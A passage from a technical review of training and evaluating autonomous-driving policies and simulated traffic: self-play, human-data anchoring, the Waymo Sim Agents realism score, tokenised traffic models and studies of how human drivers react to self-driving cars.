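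Other vehicles repeated their recorded paths throughout training and testing. In 15 of 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined, another vehicle ran into the combined policy's car because the car was no longer where the recorded driver had been. Adversarial imitation had six such cases in 40. A real driver would have avoided some of these collisions, so the table may understate the benefit of the reward. But replaying recorded paths also prevents the policy from learning that a person might brake for it, or might take its hesitation as an offer to go first.

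### Practising among copies

In self-play, the other cars are copies of the policy, so they can respond to it. The largest published example is in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that describes a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each, and one network controls all the road users. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and used no recordings of human driving.

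The cars earn rewards for reaching destinations and driving along their lanes, and incur penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs. Each car has its own random weights for most of these rewards and penalties, and the other cars can't observe its weights or its destination. Most of the cars drive in a fairly orderly way, but some tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. A policy trained among them can't rely on other cars behaving as it would, so it has to observe what they do.

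The trained policy responds to other cars. In one scripted test, it turned left if an oncoming car yielded and waited if the car kept coming. It also learned to take turns merging with other cars when lanes closed. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set every car's weights to favour safety, the cars averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. But all the other cars were equally cautious copies, so we can't infer from this figure how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

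They then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous methods on each. In Waymax, a simulator built on the Waymo recordings, the car it controlled collided in 0.43 per cent of 44,097 scenarios, compared with 4.59 per cent for a behaviour-cloning policy from earlier work. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and considered only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because another simulated car hit the policy's car or because the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

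In Waymax, the other vehicles followed paths that people had driven, but a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula, set their speeds. None of them could negotiate as a person would, so the paper's description of these as tests among human drivers is only partly true.

### Conventions that reward cannot choose

A policy that drives well among copies of itself may not drive well among people. Suppose two cars often reach a junction together, and each gets a reward of 1 if they cross without trouble. They can do this by always letting the car on the right go first, or always the car on the left. Both conventions earn the full reward, so self-play could settle on either.

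A policy that learned "left goes first" will conflict with a person who expects "right goes first". Both cars go if the person comes from the right, and both wait if the person comes from the left. The policy is behaving correctly by the standard of its training, and more self-play would only make this behavior more consistent.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out that the same applies to which side of the road to drive on. They also note that copies may learn to pass each other with less room than people need, because each copy can count on the others to react exactly as it would.

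GIGAFLOW's results are some evidence that the worry about self-play producing driving unlike a human's can be overstated. Its policy, trained by self-play with no human data, scored 0.62 on a Waymo challenge that rates how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. Several methods trained directly on human driving scored lower.

However, GIGAFLOW's reward contains many human conventions. Its maps give each lane a direction, and the reward favours following it. Other terms discourage reversing and crossing a stop line illegally. The policy's success therefore can't show that self-play alone would discover which way to drive. Who goes first at an unsignalled junction is a better test, because the reward has no term for it. But the realism score averages many aspects of driving and hardly isolates that one.

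The score also depends on things other than driving style. Adding slight random noise to the simulated positions, to imitate errors in the recordings, raised it by about two points out of a hundred. Part of the score depends on rarely colliding or leaving the road, which the policy was directly rewarded for. In Waymax, the policy strayed 5.87 metres from the recorded driver's position on average, compared with 2.26 metres for behaviour cloning, so the evidence for human-like driving is mixed. However, a car that sets off a second earlier than the recorded driver can be metres away and still drive normally.

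*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later, less successful attempt to reproduce the approach. The policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to use them on real roads. In purpose-built tests, the policies negotiated junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they did worse than GIGAFLOW on the public benchmarks. They ignored stop signs and exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights. They also relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, as one would expect of policies trained only with copies of themselves.

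### A penalty for leaving human habits

Instead of writing more rules into the reward, Cornelisse and Vinitsky let a small amount of recorded driving choose between conventions. They first trained a behaviour-cloning policy on 200 nine-second Waymo scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. Then they trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone. Training minimises

$$
(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi),
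\qquad
D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.
$$

*L* is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The clone takes action *a* with probability τ(*a*), and the new policy takes it with probability π(*a*). The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tolstaya and colleagues used to compare forecasts. In the main results, λ is 0.06, so reward still dominates.

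Suppose the clone waits at the junction 90 per cent of the time when another car comes from the right. A policy that waits 99 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.14 from the clone. One that has learned the opposite convention and waits only 1 per cent of the time has a divergence of 3.8. The simplest form of the method subtracts λ times the divergence from the reward. Both policies earn a reward of 1, but after the penalty the first scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and the second scores 1 − 0.23 = 0.77.

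A car earned a reward of 1 for getting within two metres of its destination in time and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that, in the scenes used for training and with copies of the policy driving every car, their policy reached its goal in 93 per cent of cases and collided in 3 per cent. The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes, first with copies driving every car and then with the policy driving one car while the others replayed recorded human driving.

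| Policy | Reached goal, among copies | Collided, among copies | Reached goal, among recordings | Collided, among recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour cloning | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play with reward only | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

They measured how well a policy fits in with people by how its results changed when recordings replaced copies. Since the scenes are otherwise identical, extra collisions should reflect a failure to anticipate human drivers. On the new scenes, the collision rate tripled with reward only and slightly more than doubled with the penalty, which still left about one car in seven colliding. The penalty also made the policy drive more like the recorded drivers. On the training scenes, the average distance from their paths fell by 60 per cent, while the share of goals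 reached dropped by only about a percentage point.

However, this test is an imperfect measure of compatibility because it uses replayed cars. A policy penalised for departing from recorded driving is more likely to stay where the original driver was, and so out of the replayed cars' way, even if it has learned nothing about how people respond. In the same study, a policy trained with the same penalty among replayed cars, which never respond to other drivers, collided less often among recordings (11.4 per cent) than the one trained by self-play.

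Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that the replayed drivers can't react and suggest having the policies drive alongside people in virtual reality. Yang and colleagues' junction experiment could be used for this, with drivers meeting the reward-only policy, the penalised policy and the clone without knowing which was which. If the penalty works as intended, people should hesitate less with the penalised policy than with the reward-only one, especially when both cars arrive at the same time.

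All 30 minutes come from the car that made the recordings, because its position data were the most accurate. The policy may therefore learn the cautious driving of a test car along with the local conventions.

### How much recorded driving is enough

Faster simulators have since let researchers test how much human data the method needs. The 2024 policy practised for 140 million steps over five days. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. They trained clones on amounts of driving ranging from ten minutes to 30 hours and used each clone as the anchor for a separate policy. The reward now subtracted a point for colliding or leaving the road.

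A policy trained by self-play with only a reward caused collisions in 2.1 per cent of scenes when it drove among cars replaying their recorded paths. Anchoring the training to thirty minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7 per cent, and more data made little further difference. An imitation policy trained on the whole Waymo dataset, about 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. Anchoring also reduced the share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, from 23 per cent to 2 per cent.

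The gain looks smaller when all failures are counted. With 30 minutes of data, collisions of any sort fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent, but the car left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, up from 0.6. The share of scenes completed without either failure stayed at about 97 per cent. With ten minutes of data, that share fell to 94 per cent, so a poor anchor can make driving worse.

The clearest change was in pace, with reward-only cars finishing their trips in 38 steps on average and anchored cars in 64. A policy that values early rewards more than late ones will hurry, but few people drive to arrive as fast as possible. Cornelisse and colleagues also saw the anchored cars keep larger gaps, cut in less and yield more at junctions, though they judged this from videos. On the Waymo realism challenge, 30 minutes of data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725. The imitation policy still scored higher,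 at 0.755, even though it crashed more.

On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases, three or four times their usual rate. Some of these collisions were almost unavoidable because a replayed car cut in abruptly. The researchers don't claim that any of these results will carry over to real roads.

### Imitation and practice since 2025

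Two other recent methods also use recorded driving to guide practice, but both need much more than 30 minutes of recordings. *SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small clone with a large traffic model trained on human driving, which supplies a reward for human-like behaviour. Wang and colleagues similarly kept a policy close to human driving when they moved it from Boston to Singapore.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends practice to networks that drive from camera images. It combines self-play with DAgger, so every car in the simulation produces training examples from situations the learner has reached. On a benchmark with realistic images, this method scored 14.6 points higher than behaviour cloning but only 3.1 points higher than DAgger with a single learning car. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the policy in situations it had reached itself, and a smaller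 part came from practising among other learners. In one example where the car ahead slows to a stop, the self-play policy brakes early and then steers around it, while the cloned policy fails to respond in time because its recordings contained few such moments.

PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a comparable approach in a commercial product. It says that its SuperDrive system practises negotiations with other drivers through self-play "anchored in real miles". The planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and other basic faults before the truck follows one. This check can reject a path that would hit someone, but it is less likely to catch a truck that slows as if to yield and then goes, because each of those movements can be safe on its own.

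## Simulated traffic learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Most tests of cloned and self-play policies use log replay, in which the other cars can't respond to the policy. Suppose an AV is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a car 20 metres behind it at the same speed, and the AV brakes at 3 metres per second squared where the original driver did not. The replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the AV after 3.7 seconds. A human driver who took a second to react and then braked just as hard would stop 5 metres behind the AV.

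Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed cars make people look much more aggressive than they are, while cars that follow simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, are too accommodating. An AV could therefore look worse than it is among replayed cars and better than it is among rule-based ones. To encourage behavior between these extremes, Waymo set up a public contest for *sim agents*, learned models that control the road users in a simulation.

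### How the challenge scores realism

Entrants receive the map and one second of recorded movement from each scene, then simulate the next eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. They must control up to 128 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, including the AV that made the recording, and produce 32 versions of each scene. The AV and the other road users must choose their movements separately, using only what has already happened, so that a developer could later put a different AV into the same traffic.

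Each recording shows only one of the ways a scene could have continued. The challenge therefore estimates how probable the recorded continuation is from the spread of 32 simulated ones. The original score combined four measures of movement (speed, acceleration, turning speed and changes in turning speed), three of interaction (distance to the nearest road user, time to collision and collisions) and two related to the map (distance to the road's edge and leaving the road). The 2025 version adds a measure of running red lights, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page.

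The speed component for one car works as follows:

1. Collect the car's speed at all 80 steps of all 32 versions, which gives 2,560 simulated speeds.
2. Sort them into bins and treat the share in each bin as its probability. A small extra count of 0.1 in every bin prevents any probability from being zero.
3. Look up the probability of the bin that contains each recorded speed.
4. Take the geometric mean of those probabilities over time:

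$$
\text{speed score} = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{80} P(\text{bin of recorded speed at step } t)\right]^{1/80}
$$

Suppose the recorded car spent four seconds at 8 to 10 metres per second and four seconds at 6 to 8. If 60 per cent of the simulated speeds are in the faster bin and 30 per cent in the slower one, the score is √(0.6 × 0.3), or 0.42. If the simulated speeds split evenly between the two bins, as the recorded ones did, the score is 0.5. That is the highest possible score for this car, so even a perfect copy doesn't score 1. When Montali and colleagues entered 32 exact copies of each recording, the copies scored 0.722 overall. The order of the speeds doesn't affect the score, so a simulated car that slows down when the real one sped up can still get the highest possible score.

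Collisions count once per version. If the recorded car hit nothing and the simulated car hits something in 2 of the 32 versions, the collision score is about 30/32, or 0.94.

In the first contest, cars that kept a constant speed and heading scored 0.287. The winner, MVTE, came from the only team to train in closed loop and scored 0.645. A Waymo forecasting model scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. Each new plan builds on the errors of the last one, even though replanning more often should make a driver more responsive. This is the covariate shift that also affected ChauffeurNet.

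### Choosing the next move from a vocabulary

The leading entries since 2024 have borrowed their method from language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. A traffic model of this kind predicts the next short movement of every road user. SMART, the best known, does it like this:

1. Cut recorded paths into half-second pieces and group similar ones, until 2,048 typical moves remain. One might be a slight left turn while slowing down. Each move is a *token*.
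2. Give a neural network the map and everyone's movements so far.
3. Have the network assign each road user a probability for every token.
4. Draw one token for each road user according to those probabilities.
5. Move everyone, add the result to the shared past, and repeat. Sixteen rounds make eight seconds.

Training raises the probability of the token that matches what the person did, so it is a form of behaviour cloning. But the network picks between whole moves, so it doesn't have to average them. If drivers in some situation go 60 per cent of the time and yield the rest, then with a well-trained model the car will go in about 19 of the 32 versions and yield in about 13.

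The model draws the next move for every road user at once, so no move depends on the others drawn in that round. If two cars reach a junction together and each has a 50 per cent chance of going, both will start in a quarter of the simulated versions. They can respond to each other only in the next round, half a second later. This delay is roughly a human reaction time, but *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) warns that half-second moves may make these models slow to respond when traffic changes quickly.

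MotionLM had already used tokens to forecast the movements of pairs of road users in 2023. Trajeglish and SMART, both published in 2024, used them to simulate whole scenes. The largest version of SMART, with 102 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.7614 under the 2024 rules. SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written driving rules, scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

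### Training on the model's own errors

Like other cloned policies, SMART is prone to covariate shift, and to practise on its own errors it needs a correct move for each one. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, found a way to get these moves from the recordings. They call it CAT-K, for "closest among top K":

1. Train the model by ordinary behaviour cloning.
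2. Start it in a recorded scene and list the K moves it considers most likely for each road user. They used K = 32.
3. Make the one that ends closest to where the real road user was half a second later.
4. From the same starting position, find the move in the whole vocabulary that would have ended closest to the real position, and train the model to prefer it.
5. Continue from the position reached in step 3.

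Suppose the recorded car turned left at a junction, but the model gives most of the probability to going straight. Random draws would often send the simulated car straight on, and step 4 would teach it to swerve back across the junction to rejoin the recorded turn. With CAT-K, the car turns left as long as a left turn is among its 32 most likely moves. It makes only the small errors that the model tends to make, and the recorded turn is still a sensible target for correcting them.

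The choice of K has some effect on the score. With K = 1 the model always follows its own most likely move, and with K equal to the whole vocabulary it follows the recording. On 880 validation scenes, the cloned model scored 0.7581 before this extra training. K = 5 lowered the score to 0.7423, while K = 32 raised it to 0.7616. Drawing at random from the five most likely moves, without regard to the recording, lowered the score to 0.6478.

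On the 2024 leaderboard, a SMART model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702 after CAT-K training, beating the version 14 times its size. Only about 0.003 of its 0.011 gain over the original small model, which scored 0.7591, is clearly due to CAT-K, because Zhang and colleagues reached 0.7671 by carefully tuning the small model without it.

They also used CAT-K to train a policy for the AV alone, and report 25.7 per cent fewer collisions and 33.9 per cent less off-road driving. On 880 scenes, that means collisions fell from about 50 to 37. The number of cars leaving the road fell from about five to three, a difference too small to mean much.

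CAT-K keeps every road user close to its recorded path during training. This trains the model to recover from small errors, but not to respond to an AV that does something the recorded driver never did, which is the situation developers need sim agents for.

### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Ahmadi and colleagues took a more direct route to a high score by using the score itself as a reward. The difficulty is that it describes a group of simulated versions and doesn't show which ones were good. They solve this by leaving out one version at a time:

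$$
\text{reward of version } i = \text{average of all leave-one-out scores} - \text{score without version } i
$$

Suppose there are four versions. Leaving out the first gives a score of 0.70, and leaving out any one of the others gives 0.74. The average of these four scores is 0.73, so the first version gets a reward of +0.03 and the others get −0.01 each. The first version made the group more realistic, so training makes its moves more likely.

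The table shows how Ahmadi and colleagues rescored several models under the 2025 weights. GUMP and TrajTok are two other learned traffic models.

| Model | Movement | Interaction | Map | Realism score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trajeglish | 0.4166 | 0.7845 | 0.8703 | 0.7409 |
| GUMP | 0.4780 | 0.7887 | 0.8832 | 0.7596 |
| SMART, small version | 0.4759 | 0.8039 | 0.9102 | 0.7755 |
| The same with CAT-K | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9205 | 0.7856 |
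| TrajTok | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9231 | 0.7861 |
| RLFTSim | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9210 | 0.7867 |

RLFTSim comes first, but the top scores are nearly tied. It leads TrajTok by 0.0006, and the standard error of such a score is about 0.0003 on the validation scenes. Ahmadi and colleagues had no red-light results for earlier models, so they assumed that nobody ran a red light. Their table gives TrajTok 0.7861, but *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives it 0.7852, and the whole difference is in the map measures. That paper introduced SMART-R1, another version of SMART improved by reinforcement learning, which scores 0.7855 in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). If RLFTSim lost as much as TrajTok does when red lights count, it would lead SMART-R1 by only 0.0003.

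There is also reason to discount even a precisely measured gain, because a model trained to raise a score will exploit the score's flaws. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for realism and that its flaws may partly explain the recent plateau. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, though the leaderboard remains open.

### Anchoring self-play to a token model

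Token models are slow to run, and their cars still collide more often than people do. *SPACeR* uses a token model, SMART trained with CAT-K, as a teacher for a much smaller policy that learns by self-play. The teacher receives the whole scene as input, while Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone received only what one driver could see. It rates every move of every car, including in situations that no recording contains.

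The policy's reward combines the usual penalties for crashing and leaving the road with a bonus for moves the teacher considers likely, log π_ref(*a*). A separate term penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's probabilities and the teacher's. Both terms draw the policy towards the teacher, but they favour different behaviour. If the teacher yields 60 per cent of the time and goes 40 per cent, a policy that always yields gets an average bonus of log 0.6, or −0.51. One that copies the 60–40 split gets 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.4 × (−0.92), or −0.67, so the bonus favours always yielding. The divergence penalty favours the split, because the divergence is zero for the split and 0.51 for always yielding.

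The results are consistent with this reasoning. Self-play with task rewards alone scored 0.70 for realism. Adding only the bonus gave 0.69, while adding only the divergence term gave 0.73. Then dropping the reward for reaching a destination raised the score to 0.74, probably because that reward had encouraged cars to rush.

In the main comparison, SPACeR scored 0.741, against 0.716 for self-play anchored to a clone and 0.766 for the CAT-K model. SPACeR collided and left the road less often than the CAT-K model, had a fiftieth of the parameters, and simulated 212 scenes a second instead of 22.5. The policies controlled only the vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths, so these scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

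The researchers also used SPACeR's cars as traffic for testing 38 AV planners. The planners' scores agreed less with their log-replay scores when they drove among SPACeR's cars than when they drove among CAT-K's. The researchers take this as evidence that SPACeR's cars react more. That's plausible, but cars that behaved oddly would also lower the agreement. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how the planners perform among real drivers.

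### A roundabout with real crashes

None of these models is designed to crash as often as people do. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average American driver crashes about once in a million miles. At 10 metres per second, that is a chance of about 1 in 18 million in any nine seconds. When Cornelisse and colleagues let the CAT-K version of SMART drive every car in nine-second scenes, its collision rate was 6.1 per cent. Some of those collisions may be slight overlaps between imprecise bounding boxes, but the difference is enormous. A developer who counted an AV's crashes in such traffic would therefore learn very little about the AV.

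Yan and colleagues built their simulator, NeuralNDE, to get the rare events right as well. They used a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, where roadside sensors record every vehicle 2.5 times a second. Unlike most public datasets, theirs includes the paths of cars that crashed, along with videos and police reports. The simulator works in steps of 0.4 seconds:

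1. A neural network predicts the next movements of all the vehicles from their recent ones.
2. A *conflict critic* checks whether any of them are about to collide.
3. If so, it lets the dangerous movement go ahead with a certain probability.
4. Otherwise, a second network, trained on physics and driving rules, changes the movements to avoid the collision.

For example, if the first network alone would cause 100 crashes for every real one, the critic should allow about one in a hundred of those crashes. The first network is also trained with adversarial imitation. Cars arrive at random at the recorded rate, and each simulation runs for an hour or until a crash.

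Yan and colleagues compared about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic with real traffic at the roundabout. To measure near-misses, they divided the road into 1.3-metre squares and timed the gap between one car leaving a square and another entering it. They report that NeuralNDE matched the real distribution of these gaps, as well as the rate, types and severity of crashes. It also reproduced ordinary speeds and distances between cars, and simulated how people yield much more accurately than SUMO did.

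A matching crash rate is weak evidence by itself, because a developer can adjust the critic's probability until the rate matches. The near-misses and the mix of crash types are stronger evidence, because adjusting that one probability can't make them all match. The yielding measure comes closest to testing contingent behaviour. It records the distance and speed of the nearest circulating car when an entering driver slowed below 5 miles per hour. But it leaves out drivers who saw a car coming and entered anyway, so it doesn't show which gaps people accept.

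NeuralNDE's main drawback is that it learns one place at a time. Yan and colleagues repeated their comparison of ordinary driving at a German roundabout, but had no crash records for it. Simulating realistic crashes at a thousand junctions would require crash data from many more places than the Waymo recordings or any similar collection can supply.

### What a realism score leaves out

The Sim Agents score rewards resemblance to recorded traffic, including errors in the recordings. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, checked 5,000 scenes from the Waymo training data. A road user appears to collide with something in 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths and to leave the road in 16.3 per cent. Nearly all of these collisions must be measurement errors, since the dataset records ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who does exactly what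 the recorded people did but never collides or leaves the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

Most of the sim agents' collisions and departures from the road are not mistakes human drivers make, so the aim of reproducing human mistakes doesn't justify them. These two kinds of error together determine half the score, but each counts only once per version, however bad it is. Cornelisse started with perfect copies of error-free recordings, which score 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 versions of a scene lowered the score to 0.57, but putting a collision at every step of a single version hardly changed it.

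The score can also penalise driving that differs from the recording without being worse. In one scene from the SPACeR study, the recorded car turned into a car park while the simulated one continued straight along the road. The simulated car stayed on the road but still got a low map score. Each scene has only one recording, so there is no way to know how many people would have gone straight.

The bigger problem with encounters between drivers is that they occur in only about 3 per cent of scenarios, by Jiang and colleagues' count. Suppose a model scored 0.1 lower than a rival in those scenarios and did equally well everywhere else. Its overall score would be only 0.003 lower, about as much as CAT-K gained over a well-tuned model. Two models could therefore have nearly the same leaderboard score even though one handled merges far worse. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*,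 a set of notes from a specialist workshop, Cornelisse (2025) asks how much better a score of 0.78 is than one of 0.76 and concludes that it's hard to tell. Cornelisse also writes that researchers now model ordinary driving quite well, but that rare conflicts are much harder to model because the data are sparse and people respond to conflicts in very different ways.

Entrants also control the AV themselves, so the score doesn't measure how their simulated traffic would respond to an AV controlled by someone else. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with AV policies that the entrants don't control. This would at least reveal traffic that becomes unrealistic when the AV does something new.

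### People judging simulated drivers

None of these sim agents appears to have driven against a live person in a published test. The nearest equivalent is *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at the Technical University of Munich with a different kind of model. Thirty people drove in a simulator alongside another car. A person in another room controlled that car in half of the drives, and a model called i4Driving controlled it in the rest. The model's designers wrote its rules by hand, rather than learning them from the Waymo data, and added imperfect perception and sensitivity to social pressure.

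In the three motorway situations, the pink car merged from a slip road, overtook a lorry with the participant behind it, or had to swap lanes with the participant before the road divided. Participants went through each situation three times in a row so they could try different responses, and they described what they noticed as they drove. The researchers told them that computers controlled all the cars.

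Participants rated the human driver as more realistic and more predictable than the model in all three situations. Tang and colleagues conclude that people could not reliably tell the two apart, because their ratings identified the driver correctly only 67 per cent of the time, but that is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The table for this figure also seems to have its labels swapped, since it lists 108 drives with a human driver when there were only 90. With the labels corrected and neutral ratings left out, participants rated the human as realistic in 68 of 79 drives (86 per cent) and the model in 40 of 77 (52 per cent). Participants were also not trying to guess who was driving, because they had not been told that a person might be controlling the car.

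The spoken comments are more useful than the ratings. Half the participants described the pink car failing to merge, then driving on along the hard shoulder or vanishing. This happened when they accelerated to keep it out, because the model doesn't account for cars behind the gap it is aiming for and has no alternative when a driver doesn't let it in. In the lane swap, 16 people said that the pink car cut in sharply, and eight noticed that it didn't respond to their turn signal, which the simulator didn't pass on to the model. Some complaints had more to do with the experiment than with the model. For example, the pink car often sped because it had to catch the lorry in time.

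Asking people to watch simulations would be easier than having them take part. Ahmadi and colleagues call large-scale rating impractical, citing a preliminary study in which ranking a simulation could take more than 40 seconds. At 40 seconds each, one person would need almost 500 hours to rate the Waymo test scenes, but less than six hours to rate a sample of 500. A greater drawback is that a viewer can't accelerate to see whether the other car will give way. Tang and colleagues write that people who only watch or ride along often miss substantial differences between human and machine driving.

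The Munich simulator could test the learned agents in the same way. Participants would try to stop the CAT-K model, SPACeR and a human driver from merging in the same situation, without knowing which was which. If the CAT-K model's higher realism score reflects how people interact, it should seem more human than SPACeR even after the participant does something nobody in the recordings did.

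## Robotaxis among human drivers

Recordings of human drivers interacting with each other can't show how people treat a car that they know is driving itself. Some might leave it more room because they distrust it, and others might pull out in front of it because they expect it to brake. In either case, a model trained on these recordings would incorrectly predict how people drive around a recognisable autonomous vehicle.

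### Following an AV

Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, searched Waymo's public recordings for cases of a person driving behind either the recording AV or another human driver. Both vehicles had to stay in the same lane on a straight road for at least 15 seconds, less than 85 metres apart. The researchers found 264 cases behind the AV and 1,376 behind a human. The paper calls the roads highways, but average speeds were only about 20 to 25 miles per hour.

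The researchers sorted the followers of each kind of leading vehicle separately into non-aggressive and aggressive groups, using measures such as speed, braking and distance. They left out drivers who fitted neither group. The last row of the table combines the groups, weighting each by its number of drivers.

| Followers | Distance behind AV | Distance behind human | Time gap behind AV | Time gap behind human |
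|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-aggressive | 21.7 m | 18.2 m | 2.75 s | 2.69 s |
| Aggressive | 14.1 m | 12.9 m | 2.24 s | 1.98 s |
| Both groups | 17.4 m | 16.7 m | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

In both the aggressive and the non-aggressive group, drivers stayed farther behind the AV than behind a human. When the groups are combined, the difference in time gap disappears, and the slightly longer distance behind the AV is consistent with the slightly higher speed there (9.8 metres per second against 9.3). The way drivers were sorted probably explains the difference within each group. The sorting put 56 per cent of the drivers behind the AV in the aggressive group, but only 29 per cent of those behind a human. If a driver with a time gap of 2.3 seconds counts as non-aggressive behind a human but aggressive behind an AV, moving such drivers from the non-aggressive group to the aggressive one raises the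 average time gap of both groups, even if nobody drives differently.

Wen and colleagues also fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each case and found significant differences in the desired time gap and the maximum acceleration. But they compared the same groups, so these results have the same weakness.

They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the followers preferred. At 12 to 16 metres per second, non-aggressive drivers appeared to prefer a distance of 22 to 28 metres behind an AV and 14 to 20 metres behind a human. Aggressive drivers appeared to prefer travelling 2 to 2.5 metres per second slower than the AV. Anyone who did that for 15 seconds would fall at least 30 metres farther back, so drivers can't follow this way for long. The learned model reproduced distances behind the AV better than the Intelligent Driver Model, with a normalised error of about 0.21 compared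 with 0.27. It therefore describes these followers fairly well, but the fit doesn't show that they were reacting to the car ahead being automated.

Even if people clearly drove differently around the AV, it could be because they recognised it or because it accelerates and brakes more smoothly than most cars. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and Wen and colleagues warn that another company's AV might have a different effect.

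### Changing the label and the driving separately

One way to separate the effect of a car's driving from the effect of people's beliefs about the car is to keep the driving the same and change only the beliefs. Soni, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands with 18 people in their own cars. A professional driver drove the test car throughout. In half of the conditions, the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see.

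Each run started with the participant parked beside the road while the test car approached at 40 kilometres per hour. The participant lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out. They then followed the car for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down.

Participants were willing to pull out into a significantly smaller gap when the car looked like an AV, and they left less room after overtaking it. Those who had received favourable information about the AV also came closer to it. Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers may take advantage of AVs. However, participants signalled their gap choices by lowering a hand, which is less risky than pulling out. The researchers had also shown them pictures of both versions of the car, so many could probably guess what the study was about.

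Soni and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, those who believed in AVs followed them more closely, sceptics stayed farther back, and neutral drivers made no distinction. A simulator study found no difference in driving when the AV was clearly marked. Averaging believers and sceptics together could easily hide these opposite effects.

A larger simulator experiment varied the AVs' driving as well as their appearance. Researchers randomly assigned 95 people to meet defensive AVs, aggressive AVs or a mixture (Reddy, Farah and Hoogendoorn, 2025, *Driving simulator dataset on human driven vehicles' gap acceptance behaviour*). Each person drove four scenarios, which differed in whether the AVs were recognisable and how they drove, and had to find gaps in traffic at three T-junctions. *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated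 vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) reports that people waited for larger gaps when the AVs were recognisable and aggressive.

This seems to contradict the Dutch road test, in which people accepted smaller gaps, but the car in that test drove steadily and gave nobody a reason to fear it. Labelling a car as an AV may make people bolder if they think AVs are careful, and more cautious once they have met some that aren't. If so, a model can't learn one fixed "response to an AV", because the response depends on the car's reputation. Where AVs are new, as in Australia, people will rely mostly on news and hearsay. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days*, writes that Tesla's system is already available there and that Waymo is exploring a robotaxi service.

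### Stopping at the wrong moment

AVs are known partly for stopping unexpectedly. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied such stops in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They collected 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts testing self-driving cars, and examined short sequences in detail.

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes an encounter from the study. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street, wanting to cross where there is no crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but then the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

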